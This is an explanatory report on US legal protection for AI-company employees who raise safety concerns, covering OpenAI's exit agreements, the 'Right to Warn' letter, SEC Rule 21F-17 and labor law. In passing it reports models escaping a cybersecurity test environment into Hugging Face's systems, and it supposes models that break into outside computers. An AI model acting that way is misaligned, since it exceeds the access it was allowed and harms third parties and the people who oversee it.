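# Legal protection for AI workers who raise safety concerns: agency powers and statutes

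## What stops an AI worker from raising a safety concern?

A whistleblower is a current or former worker who reports wrongdoing or danger at their workplace to someone inside or outside the company. The United States has no general law protecting whistleblowers. Congress and the states have passed many separate laws, most of which cover one industry or one kind of offence. California passed one for AI companies, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, but Congress has not yet passed an equivalent.

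The problem is acute at AI companies because so much of the relevant knowledge stays inside them. Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the people who helped build a model are often the only ones with the information and expertise to recognize its risks. A government could also learn of those risks by requiring safety tests, outside audits or incident reports, but when they wrote in mid-2025, the United States required almost none of these.

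### Employment at will

Most private employees in the United States work at will. Either side can end the job at any time, and the employer doesn't need a reason, as long as the real motive isn't one that a law or contract forbids. (The exception among the states is Montana, where employers need good cause once a probationary period has passed.) An engineer who is fired after giving a warning therefore has to find a rule against firing people for that kind of warning, show that it covers her, and show that the warning was why she was fired.

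Proving that an objection led to a dismissal is often the hardest step for a worker, since an at-will employer can offer almost any other explanation. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by advocates of stronger protection, gives the example of a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and gave another reason, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and neither can her former colleagues, who must decide whether to object to the next launch.

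The First Amendment restrains the government, not private employers. It gives public employees some protection when they speak as citizens on matters of public concern, but a private company that fires an engineer over a newspaper interview has not violated the Constitution. Courts in most states allow a claim for wrongful termination in violation of public policy, and Gantt, a Harvard law student writing for the labor-law blog OnLabor, thinks that someone fired for disclosing a serious AI risk might win one. But a worker can bring that claim only after being fired, and someone still deciding whether to speak wants to know beforehand that the company cannot fire her for it.

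Contracts are a second obstacle. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids a worker from revealing the company's confidential information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even when the criticism is based on public facts. An engineer who has signed only an NDA can say publicly that she thinks her former employer is reckless, but she can't reveal the test results that led her to think so. If she has also signed a non-disparagement agreement, she can't publicly criticize the company either.

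### What a law can do for the speaker

A legislature that wants such people to come forward can do four different things for them, and many statutes do only one or two.

The law can forbid retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion, threats or other harm done to a worker because of a report. No American law does this for every report. Each sets conditions on who makes the report, what it is about, who receives it and what the worker believes. A report that meets these conditions is a protected disclosure. If a worker gives an honest and accurate warning to the wrong office, the law may still let her employer dismiss her for it. Statutes also differ on who may enforce the ban. Some give the worker a private right of action, which means she can sue, while under others she has to wait for an agency to act.

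A law can void a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) that stops a worker from speaking. A ban on dismissal does little for someone who has already left, because the company can still sue her for breaking her NDA. The lawsuit might well fail, but Bullock and Arnold observe that the threat of it can discourage her anyway. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, the auditing arm of Congress, which found that sweeping NDAs deter reporting even when no court would enforce them, because employees do not know they are unenforceable.

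An agency can designate an office that receives reports, keeps the reporter's identity confidential and has staff able to judge the reports. Finding qualified staff is difficult for AI concerns because few public bodies employ people who could evaluate a claim about a model's behavior.

An agency can also pay whistleblowers a reward. According to Bullock and Arnold, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the markets for shares and other investments, had paid over $2.2 billion to more than 444 whistleblowers by mid-2025 under a program that began in 2012. A reward can leave a worker better off for having spoken, whereas a worker who wins a retaliation case recovers some of what she lost, perhaps years later.

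An agency may be able to protect AI workers without waiting for Congress if it already has the power to make binding rules, bring cases or issue guidance. Guidance explains how the agency reads the law, but it is not legally binding and the agency can withdraw it.

### The OpenAI exit agreements

In 2024 the public learned how OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had used its contracts. That April Daniel Kokotajlo resigned after two years of working on governance and safety at the company. The NZ Herald reported that he told his team by email he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" as its systems approached human-level intelligence. He also declined to sign the company's standard exit papers.

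Kokotajlo did not mention the papers at first. On 11 May, in a comment on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, he confirmed that he had given up his equity by refusing a non-disparagement agreement. He put the equity at about 85% of his family's net worth, and press estimates ranged from $1.7 million to $2 million, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that advises workers at AI companies.

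Six days later, the news site Vox published the terms in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024). Piper reported that the agreement barred former employees from ever criticizing OpenAI or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all of their vested equity, the stake in the company that an employee has already earned by staying for an agreed time. At a startup, that stake can be worth far more than the salary. Piper noted that non-disclosure agreements are common in Silicon Valley but that threatening vested equity to obtain one is uncommon. The secrecy clause helps explain why the practice lasted so long, since people who had signed could not describe the terms.

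OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized on 18 May. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known of it. Vox responded on 22 May by publishing the documents. A termination letter with the signature of Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release "in order to retain" their equity. Incorporation papers for the company that handled the equity, which Altman had signed in April 2023, allowed OpenAI to reduce a dismissed employee's vested holding to zero at its sole discretion. Kwon dated the exit provision to 2019, while AIWI traces the practice to 2017.

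OpenAI pressed people harder in its correspondence than in its contracts. In two cases that Vox reviewed, it gave people seven days to sign. When one of them asked for two more weeks, a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity". Another man refused the first agreement and sought legal advice. OpenAI then stopped saying that it could cancel his shares and told him instead that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. OpenAI was a private company whose shares did not trade on any exchange, so these occasional sales, which the company organized, were the usual way to turn shares into money. A person excluded from them would still own equity worth millions on paper but might be unable to sell it. OpenAI could exclude people in this way without contradicting Altman's statement that it had taken nothing back.

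On 23 May, OpenAI promised former employees in a memo that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed exit papers, and would not enforce the non-disparagement terms, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. OpenAI also said it would drop such clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones, except where the promise was mutual. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the release as covering "a majority" of past employees. The number of people released is hard to establish. AIWI counts five who have said publicly that OpenAI released them, and repeats an estimate that over 500 may have signed. OpenAI's only statement to Vox about tender offers was that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did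 not expect this to change.

Press coverage brought about the reversal, without an order from any court or agency. The law that had allowed OpenAI to propose such terms did not change, so any other AI company could propose similar ones, as Bullock and Arnold remark. Anthropic, a rival developer, acknowledged in July 2024 that its standard severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms. It said it had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce them. The same month, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC about their company's agreements, and Grassley (2024), the Republican senator from Iowa, took up their complaint in a letter to Altman.

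### The "Right to Warn" letter

Kokotajlo and others meanwhile turned a dispute about exit papers into a general demand. On 4 June 2024 thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI and two had worked or still worked at Google DeepMind, as TIME reported; six withheld their names, among them all four who were still at OpenAI. They asked advanced AI companies to commit to four principles:

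1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and will not punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organization.
3. It will support open criticism, and let current and former employees raise such concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, provided that they protect trade secrets.
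4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signatories qualified the fourth request, which goes furthest. They accepted that workers should not release confidential information needlessly, and should use an adequate anonymous process first once one existed. Until then, they wanted to keep the freedom to go to the public. All four requests were for voluntary promises by companies. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous integrity line, which had opened that April, and a new safety committee.

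Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted how little specific wrongdoing the signatories alleged. Kokotajlo's one concrete example in the press was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer added that the signatories would probably answer that their agreements forbade them to say more. Kokotajlo's case partly supports this. He had refused the exit agreement, so he could call OpenAI reckless, but the confidentiality terms he accepted on joining still barred him from publishing the evidence. Readers therefore could not tell whether the signatories alleged so little because they lacked evidence or because their contracts kept them from sharing it.

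The letter's complaint about whistleblower law has influenced later legislation more than its other complaints. The signatories wrote that "ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity", and that regulators did not yet cover many of the risks that worried them. A typical statute protects an employee who reasonably believes that she is reporting a violation. If no rule forbids a company to release a dangerous model, the statute does not cover her report about the release, however serious the danger.

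Bullock and Arnold consider a hypothetical company whose evaluators find that a new model, with a little manipulation, will plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, misstates the test results in public and releases the model. A prosecutor might find a broad criminal law that applies after a disaster, but Bullock and Arnold think it is "highly uncertain" beforehand whether the company's conduct is illegal. The legal position of an employee who confidentially reports the results to the government is also highly uncertain.

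US federal employees can already report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, a standard that protects warnings of serious, identifiable harm even if nobody has broken a law. Railroad workers can similarly report hazardous conditions. Extending such a standard is difficult because danger is less clearly defined than illegality. Bullock and Arnold concede that too broad a law might let a disgruntled employee give technical secrets to a competitor and claim it was a warning.

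The signatories' complaint is stronger for reports about the danger itself than for reports about what companies say about it, because a false statement to investors can be illegal even when the model it describes is not. So whether the law protects a worker who reports a danger may depend on facts that have little to do with how dangerous the model is.

### The engineer's case

A hypothetical case, with small changes, shows what can stop a worker from raising a concern. A product engineer at a large AI company in California has no safety role and has signed an NDA. While testing a feature, she finds that a model can break into computer systems outside the company. She tells her manager, and when nothing happens, she tells someone outside the company. The company dismisses her.

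In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation got out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Sayidali and colleagues find it unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had seen that risk beforehand and reported it to a government body.

The engineer's case has four versions:

- Version A: the company has broken no law, and she tells a federal agency.
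- Version B: the company has told investors that its tests found no such problem, and she reports this to the authorities.
- Version C: the company has breached the safety framework that it published, and she reports that breach to the authorities.
- Version D: she tells a journalist.

Some statutes protect only workers with particular duties, so a worker's job title matters as well as what she discovers. A product engineer may find a danger that her company never assigned her to look for. The letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* says that ordinary law neglects the situation in version A. In versions B and C, the model is as dangerous as in A, but the company has also said something untrue or failed to do what it said it would. Version D changes only who hears the concern, and it comes closest to the letter's fourth request, which asked companies to tolerate public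 disclosure once every other process had failed.

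## What can the Securities and Exchange Commission do for AI workers?

The SEC polices what companies tell investors and relies partly on insiders to find out when companies lie. It has no power over the safety of AI models. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress gave those insiders rewards and a right to sue over retaliation. An AI worker can use these protections if her concern about a model is also a concern about what the company told investors. An SEC rule also limits the contracts that an AI company may ask its staff to sign, whether or not anyone has a fraud to report.

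### Rule 21F-17

The SEC adopted Rule 21F-17, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations* (eCFR), in 2011 to carry out the Dodd-Frank Act. Under paragraph (a), "no person may take any action to impede an individual" from contacting the SEC's staff directly about "a possible securities law violation". This includes enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement over such contact, with a narrow exception for agreements about lawyers' work for their clients. Under paragraph (b), once an employee has contacted the staff, they may talk to her without first asking her company's lawyers.

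The rule is broad because its wording is general. "Any action" includes putting a clause in a contract, so the SEC can act before a company sues anyone. "No person" covers companies that aren't listed on any exchange. The "individual" can be a product engineer with no safety role, or someone who left the company years ago. Because the violation need only be "possible", the rule applies even if the individual turns out to be wrong about it.

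The SEC first used the rule against a confidentiality agreement in *In the Matter of KBR, Inc* (2015). KBR, a Houston engineering company, asked witnesses in its internal investigations to sign a statement that they were "prohibited from discussing any particulars regarding this interview" without its law department's approval, and that they could be fired for disobeying. The SEC knew of no employee whom the statement had stopped from contacting the agency, and of no attempt by KBR to enforce the statement. The SEC still found a violation because the wording required employees to get permission from company lawyers before going to a regulator. KBR paid $130,000 without admitting or denying the findings. It also agreed to try to contact the US employees who had signed since August 2011 and tell them that they didn't need permission to go to a regulator.

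KBR's corrected statement lets employees, without telling the company, report possible violations of federal law to any government agency or to Congress and make any other disclosure that federal whistleblower law protects. An AI company could use the same wording in its NDAs. That wording would let an engineer report fraud, but probably not a dangerous model whose release broke no law, unless another federal statute protected that report.

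### Enforcement since 2015

Monolith Resources, an energy and technology company, was privately held, as OpenAI still is. It let departing employees report to agencies but made some of them waive any reward for doing so. The SEC (2023) treated the waiver as an impediment to reporting because rewards exist to encourage people to come forward, and Monolith paid $225,000. The law firm Willkie counts only 22 such agreements. Another firm, Ballard Spahr (2023), reports that the SEC again found no evidence that the clause had discouraged anyone from reporting.

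Financial firms have paid much more. D. E. Shaw, an investment firm, settled for $10 million in September 2023. It had made new employees promise not to disclose confidential information to anyone outside the firm, with no exception for the SEC. To collect deferred pay, some departing employees also had to declare that they had filed no complaint with a government agency. Mondaq describes a settled case in which the SEC objected to an employer requiring a similar declaration for separation pay. Of the companies in these cases, D. E. Shaw behaved most like OpenAI, which had required departing employees to sign an agreement to keep their vested equity.

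In January 2024, J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million over settlement agreements that required customers to keep the settlements secret. Customers could answer questions from the SEC but could not contact it first. That September, seven public companies, including the credit bureaus Equifax and TransUnion, settled for a total of about $3 million, mostly over agreements that required employees to waive whistleblower rewards.

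A company can also break the rule without using a contract. Ballard Spahr reports that a majority of the SEC's commissioners thought a company had impeded a whistleblower by limiting his access to files, even though he had already contacted the agency. On that view, an AI company would risk breaking the rule if it cut off an engineer's access to test results because she had gone to the SEC.

The SEC still brings these cases, though less often. In May 2026 Foot Locker paid $148,000 because about 148 departing employees had signed a waiver of rewards in return for severance pay. Ervine (2026), in *SEC Enforcement*, notes that the company had dropped the clause in 2024 and that there was no sign it had been enforced. She also quotes lawyers at Debevoise, who think the current Commission "may be less active" on the rule but expect its staff to pursue clear violations. The SEC's workforce shrank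 by 17% in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Outten & Golden, a law firm that represents employees.

The penalties would be small for a leading AI company. Foot Locker paid about $1,000 per signed agreement and Monolith about $10,000. If 500 people signed OpenAI's exit papers, as one estimate suggests, those rates would produce a penalty of between $500,000 and $5 million, while OpenAI is seeking investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The SEC applies no fixed rate and can seek more, as it did from D. E. Shaw. But the duty to notify former employees may matter more to workers than the fine, because people who learn that a clause doesn't bind them know they can speak.

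Small penalties also weaken the financial incentive to report a bad contract. According to the law firm Kramer Levin, the SEC pays whistleblowers only when their information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. Monolith, KBR and Foot Locker all paid less than that.

Companies nearly always settle, so courts have seldom ruled on how far the SEC's authority extends. Bishop, in *SEC Settles More Rule 21F-17(a) Cases, But Has It Exceeded Its Authority?*, doubts that it extends as far as the agency thinks. One objection is that the rule binds any "person", which is broader than the statute behind it. A federal court in New York rejected this argument, according to a post in The National Law Review. The objection is stronger in cases about customers, such as J.P. Morgan's, than in cases about employment contracts, because Congress plainly meant the statute to restrain employers.

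### The complaint against OpenAI

OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, on 1 July 2024, according to the letter that Grassley sent to Altman a month later. They had already given the agency copies of OpenAI's agreements. Their lawyers asked the commissioners to approve an investigation of the company's past NDAs and to review its efforts to correct them. They alleged four violations:

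- The non-disparagement clauses had no exemption for reports of securities violations to the SEC. An employee could therefore think that a complaint to a regulator counted as forbidden criticism.
- Employees needed the company's consent before they disclosed confidential information to federal authorities. KBR's witnesses had faced nearly the same requirement.
- Employees had to keep the agreements themselves confidential, although the agreements were the evidence of the violation.
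- Employees had to waive compensation that Congress had meant as an incentive to report. Monolith had paid a penalty for such a waiver ten months earlier.

The lawyers cited an earlier SEC settlement for each allegation. If the contracts contained the terms the lawyers alleged, the legal case was strong. OpenAI could not have defended itself by showing that the contracts had silenced no one, or that it had since changed them, because KBR had paid a penalty despite both. The lawyers also relied on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which asked agencies to use existing law against AI risks. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but that did not change Rule 21F-17.

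OpenAI told the Washington Post, which published the letter, that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. This response addressed the first allegation for employees who left later, but not the consent requirement or the waiver in contracts that people had already signed.

Grassley asked for the revised agreements, the number of SEC investigations OpenAI had faced since 2023, and a list of every employee request to disclose information to federal authorities, with the company's answer to each. The list could have shown whether OpenAI ever used its power to refuse consent. He set a deadline of 15 August 2024.

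As of December 2026, the SEC appears to have made no order against OpenAI public over these agreements. It may still be investigating or may have dropped the case, since it usually investigates in confidence and seldom announces when it drops one. The SEC generally has five years to seek a civil penalty. It could therefore seek one until early 2029 for agreements from early 2024, but its time to do so for the oldest agreements has probably run out.

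### Retaliation claims under Dodd-Frank and Sarbanes-Oxley

Only the SEC can enforce Rule 21F-17, and the penalties go to the government. A worker who has lost her job needs her own claim, and two statutes may provide one.

The Dodd-Frank Act forbids any employer, listed or private, to retaliate against a whistleblower who has reported a securities violation. She can sue in federal court, generally within six years, and can win her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and her legal costs. But the Act defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice president at Digital Realty Trust, had reported suspected violations only to senior management when the company dismissed him. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held unanimously that he had no claim under the Act. An employee who goes to her manager first, as most company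 policies advise, therefore has no protection under Dodd-Frank until she also reports to the SEC. The SEC's rules require that report to be in writing.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees who report internally to a supervisor, as well as those who report to a federal agency or a member of Congress. The employee must reasonably believe that she is reporting mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, or a violation of an SEC rule or a federal law against shareholder fraud. She has only 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, and can move her case to federal court if the department has not decided it within 180 days of her complaint. She can recover her job and her lost pay, but not the double back pay available under Dodd-Frank. A company cannot use an arbitration clause in her employment contract to keep the case out of court, though federal appeals courts have let companies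 do that with Dodd-Frank claims.

Sarbanes-Oxley also makes it easier for a worker to prove why the company dismissed her. She has to show that her report contributed to the decision. The company must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024) that she does not have to prove the company meant to retaliate.

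The main limit for AI workers is that Sarbanes-Oxley applies to companies with registered securities, mostly listed ones, and to their consolidated subsidiaries. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court extended it to some employees of private contractors that work for listed companies. The contractor in *Lawson* ran investment funds that had no employees of their own, and lower courts have been wary of applying the decision to ordinary suppliers. It may therefore not protect workers at an AI developer that sells services to listed companies.

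Sarbanes-Oxley also made it a crime to retaliate against someone, including by interfering with their job, for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offense. This provision applies to private companies too, and the maximum sentence is ten years in prison. OpenAI's whistleblowers cited it in their letter. However, a dismissed engineer cannot bring the case herself and needs a prosecutor willing to take it.

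### Which AI companies have listed their shares

Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta were public companies long before they built large AI models, so Sarbanes-Oxley already applied to them. In 2026 it began to apply to more AI companies. SpaceX, which operates the chatbot Grok, listed in June. Anthropic (2026) publicly filed its registration statement, the document a company submits to the SEC before first selling shares to the public, on 26 October. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November after it had raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

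OpenAI remains private. In June it announced that it had submitted a confidential draft of its paperwork to go public, and said some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company", according to Engadget's *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*. By 1 December it had moved the listing to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). A company comes under Sarbanes-Oxley's retaliation section only after its registration takes effect, so a draft or a filing isn't enough.

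The same warning can therefore have different legal consequences at two rival companies. The table covers an employee who is fired for reporting her reasonable belief that her company has deceived investors.

| Her report before the dismissal | Listed company, such as Anthropic | Private company, such as OpenAI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| To her manager only | Sarbanes-Oxley | Usually neither statute |
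| To another federal agency or a member of Congress | Sarbanes-Oxley | Usually neither statute |
| To the SEC in writing | Both statutes | Dodd-Frank |

A stock market listing also gives employees more company statements to check against what they know. A listed company has to publish regular reports that describe its main risks, while a private company makes its claims to a small group of investors, often in documents that its engineers never see.

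### When a safety problem misleads investors

The SEC's general antifraud rule, Rule 10b-5, covers sales of private shares as well as listed ones, so it would apply to OpenAI's funding rounds and tender offers. A company breaks the rule if it knowingly or recklessly makes a false statement of material fact to investors, or leaves out a fact whose omission makes its other statements misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. To decide whether a possible event is material, courts consider both how likely it is and how much it would affect the company.

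A safety problem can meet this test. Suppose a developer tells investors that its model cannot attack outside computer systems, but its own tests have found that the model can. Corporate customers might leave, regulators might step in and victims might sue, all of which would reduce the value of the shares. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) reports from Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes its shares to buyers, that more than half of the Fortune 500 companies had each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue over a year. Someone thinking of buying those shares would want to know about a flaw that might drive such customers away.

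A claim that a company misled investors about safety fails if the company simply kept quiet. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024) that pure silence does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that deals with misleading statements. The law is stricter about the registration statement for a public offering, where a company can be liable for omitting facts that the SEC's rules require. Vague assurances are also hard to challenge, because courts often treat a phrase such as "safety is our priority" as talk that no reasonable investor would rely on.

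Broken promises are also difficult to treat as securities fraud. On the day Anthropic listed, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to have confidence in its systems' safety, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. If the company later rushed a release, an employee could reasonably say that it had broken this promise. To call that securities fraud, she would also have to show that Amodei did not mean the promise when he made it, or that it implied something false about how the company already worked.

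A company can also protect itself by disclosing the danger. *Inside Anthropic's mega $64 billion IPO* (Goel, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing warns that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society if developers are not responsible. The Cyprus Mail article adds that the prospectus mentions outputs that people could interpret as deceptive or manipulative. An investor who has read this will struggle to claim she wasn't warned that AI was dangerous. But a general warning doesn't excuse every omission. In a 2021 case about Alphabet, the federal appeals court that covers California held that a company may mislead investors if it describes a risk as something that might happen when it already has. A developer might face the same argument if it warned that its models "could" break into outside systems when it knew that one already had.

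The most serious limit is that the importance of a danger under securities law depends on what it would cost investors. A model might expose millions of people who own no shares in the company to a small chance of disaster and still have little effect on the share price, especially if the company expected never to pay for the damage.

### The engineer's report to the SEC

In version A, the company has broken no law and told investors nothing false. Neither retaliation statute protects the engineer, even if she contacts the SEC, because she has no securities violation to report. If her NDA forbids reports to regulators without the company's consent, the SEC could penalize the company for that clause. The penalty would not get her job back or allow her to disclose the test results.

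Her case is much stronger in version B, where the company has told investors that its tests found no such problem, because she has seen a result that contradicts a specific factual claim. She doesn't have to prove fraud or understand securities law as a lawyer would, and it doesn't matter that she has no safety role. If she writes to the SEC before the company dismisses her, Dodd-Frank covers her at both OpenAI and Anthropic. If she has told only her manager, Sarbanes-Oxley would cover her at Anthropic, but at OpenAI she would probably have no claim under either statute.

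The timing of her discovery could still weaken her case. If the company spoke to investors before she ran her test, and no one there knew of the problem, its statement was honest at the time. The same statement would be much harder to defend if the company repeated it when it next sold shares, after she had warned her manager. But she may not know what the company told investors, particularly if it is private, and without knowing that, she can't tell whether she is in version A or version B.

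## Do labor agencies protect speech about AI risks?

Federal labor law can protect workers even if they have no false statement to report. The National Labor Relations Board enforces the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which covers workers who act together over pay and working conditions. The Department of Labor enforces the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which covers workers who report hazards in their own workplaces. Congress wrote both laws to protect workers from harm, so an engineer who fears that a model will harm the public has to show that her warning was also about her workplace.

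### Who can use Section 7

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act gives employees the right to form unions, bargain collectively and take part in other "concerted activities" for their "mutual aid or protection". An employer that fires someone for exercising this right commits an unfair labor practice. The National Labor Relations Board can order the employer to reinstate the worker and can obtain back pay, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *NLRB uses new tool to help us understand our rights*. Employees have these rights even without a union, according to Fennemore Craig's *What New Employer-Friendly NLRB Leadership Means for Arizona Employers* (2026).

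The Act excludes independent contractors and supervisors, and the Supreme Court held in 1974 that it also excludes managers. A supervisor uses independent judgment to hire, discipline, assign or direct other employees. A manager has real discretion in making or carrying out company policy. Job titles don't determine either status. A product engineer who directs nobody probably has Section 7 rights, whatever her salary. A research lead who assigns work to a team, or an executive who decides whether a model is safe enough to release, may have none. The Act is therefore less likely to cover people who have more say in a release.

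Employees must also act in concert. Open Casebook's *Self-Organization and Protected Concerted Activity* gives the example of workers who walked out of a machine shop together because it had too little heat. Someone who acts alone has a much weaker claim. In *Meyers Industries* (1984), an employer fired Kenneth Prill, a truck driver who had complained about faulty brakes and, after an accident, asked a state agency to inspect the truck. The Board found no violation because Prill had acted only for himself, even though bad brakes would have endangered anyone who drove the truck. A lone worker can still qualify for protection if she is trying to start group action or is passing on a complaint that her colleagues share.

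The Board has changed its test for when a complaint counts as shared. In *Alstate* (2019), it refused to protect an airport worker who had complained about tips in front of his colleagues. OnLabor's *To Protect Concerted Activity, the NLRB Should Overturn Alstate* objected that the Board had made protection depend on whether the complaint was likely to achieve anything. In *Miller Plastic Products* (2023), the Board returned to weighing all the circumstances. Crystal Carey, the Board's general counsel, who decides which cases to prosecute, wrote in *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities* (2026) that she intends to ask the Board to revisit *Miller Plastic*. If she succeeds, an engineer who tells a staff meeting that "we are all worried about this release" may find it harder to show that she was speaking for anyone else.

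### When a danger to the public is also a workplace issue

The leading case on "mutual aid or protection" is the Supreme Court's *Eastex, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1978). A Texas paper company refused to let employees hand out a union newsletter at its plant. The newsletter urged them to write to legislators about a proposed change to the state constitution that would affect unions, and criticized a presidential veto of a higher minimum wage. The company argued that Section 7 covered only disputes with an employer over matters the employer could control. The Court disagreed by seven votes to two. It held that Section 7 protects employees who go to agencies, courts or legislators to improve their lot as employees, and those who act in support of employees of other companies.

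Professionals can also rely on this principle. In *Kaiser Engineers v. National Labor Relations Board* (1976), the Ninth Circuit sided with engineers who had lobbied legislators about the immigration of foreign engineers, which could affect their own job security. The Supreme Court has cited the decision with approval. The Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court for California, where several leading AI companies have their headquarters.

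An engineer therefore doesn't lose protection just because she takes a complaint to a regulator or to Congress, but the subject of her complaint may leave her unprotected. The Supreme Court accepted in *Eastex* that the link to employees' interests as employees could become too "attenuated" for Section 7 to apply, and left the Board to decide when that happens.

The Board has decided in cases about patients whether to protect workers who raise concerns about other people's safety. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), two nurses had called a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home. They had acted together and the danger was serious, but the Board denied them protection because they were concerned about the residents and not about their own working conditions. In *Misericordia Hospital v. NLRB* (1980), by contrast, a federal appeals court protected a nurse who had helped write a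 critical report to her hospital's accreditors. That report dealt partly with staffing, which affects nurses as well as patients.

This distinction would also apply to AI engineers, even those worried about the same model. If several of them report that a model can break into other people's computers, they resemble the nurses who called the hotline. If they complain that managers give them two days for tests that need two weeks and then blame them for what they miss, they are also complaining about their own jobs.

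Gaskins (2026) argues in *Sustainability Meets Solidarity* that workers who campaign about climate change can bring themselves within Section 7 by framing it as a workplace issue. AI workers could try the same argument, but theirs would be weaker, because an engineer whose model attacks a distant company may notice nothing at work, whereas a roofer feels a heatwave on the job. According to SHRM's *Group Activity to Aid Nonemployees Can Be Protected*, the Board has also protected an employee who supported the rehiring of a former co-worker, in a ruling that covers advocacy for interns and others outside the Act. Extending that protection to advocacy for the general public would be a large step. One of the Board's reasons in *Eastex* was that workers who support others may get support in return in their own disputes, and strangers are unlikely to do that for an engineer.

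### Disloyalty to the employer

Workers in a labor dispute can still lose protection by publicly attacking the company's product. In 1949, technicians at a broadcaster in Charlotte, North Carolina, were arguing with their employer over how it could dismiss staff. Some of them distributed 5,000 handbills complaining that its television service treated Charlotte as a "second-class" city. The handbills didn't mention the dispute. The company fired ten technicians, one of whom turned out not to have taken part.

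In *Labor Board v. Electrical Workers* (1953), which lawyers usually call *Jefferson Standard* after the broadcaster, the Supreme Court held that disloyalty was good cause for dismissing nine of the technicians, even though they had not deliberately misstated any facts. The majority held it against them that they had presented themselves as experts speaking for the public and had asked for nothing as employees. A safety researcher would normally consider both points in her favor. Three justices dissented, warning that a standard as vague as "loyalty" would leave too much to the personal judgment of Board members and judges.

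The National Labor Relations Board now asks whether a public statement makes clear that it is connected to a labor dispute, and whether it is so disloyal, reckless or maliciously untrue that it loses protection. A statement can lose protection even if it mentions the dispute. In *MikLin Enterprises v. NLRB* (2017), workers at a Jimmy John's sandwich franchise who wanted paid sick leave put up posters suggesting that customers might be eating sandwiches made by sick staff. A federal appeals court held that the franchise could fire them for the posters, although the risk to customers was the main reason anyone outside the shop would care about sick leave. AI workers who publicize a dangerous model to support a demand about their own conditions would run a similar risk of losing protection.

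### A joint letter compared with one engineer's warning

Suppose twenty engineers publish a letter asking their company to stop using non-disparagement agreements and threatening people's vested equity. They have acted together, and both the agreements and the equity are terms of their employment. Under *Eastex*, they can appeal to people outside the company, and engineers at a rival firm can sign in support. Those who are not supervisors or managers would have a strong claim to protection, provided they reveal no trade secrets.

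The "Right to Warn" letter made a similar demand, but its signatories also warned about AI's dangers to the public. It is unclear whether Section 7's protection of one part of a document can extend to the rest. In *Eastex*, the administrative law judge thought it could, the appeals court thought it could not, and the Supreme Court found no need to decide.

An engineer who writes on her own that a model can attack outside computers is in a much worse position. She has acted alone, her subject is the company's product, and the people she wants to help are not employees. Adding nineteen colleagues' names would solve only the first problem.

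### Severance agreements after *McLaren Macomb*

The Board can also act against contracts that keep workers quiet. In 2020 McLaren Macomb, a hospital in Michigan, permanently furloughed eleven employees. It offered them severance pay if they promised to keep the terms confidential and not to disparage the hospital. In 2023 the Board held that an employer breaks the law by offering a severance agreement with broad terms of this kind, whether or not the employee signs it, as Foley & Lardner's *A New NLRB Roadmap for Reversing McLaren Macomb* explains. A federal appeals court upheld the order against the hospital in 2024 without ruling on the Board's new test.

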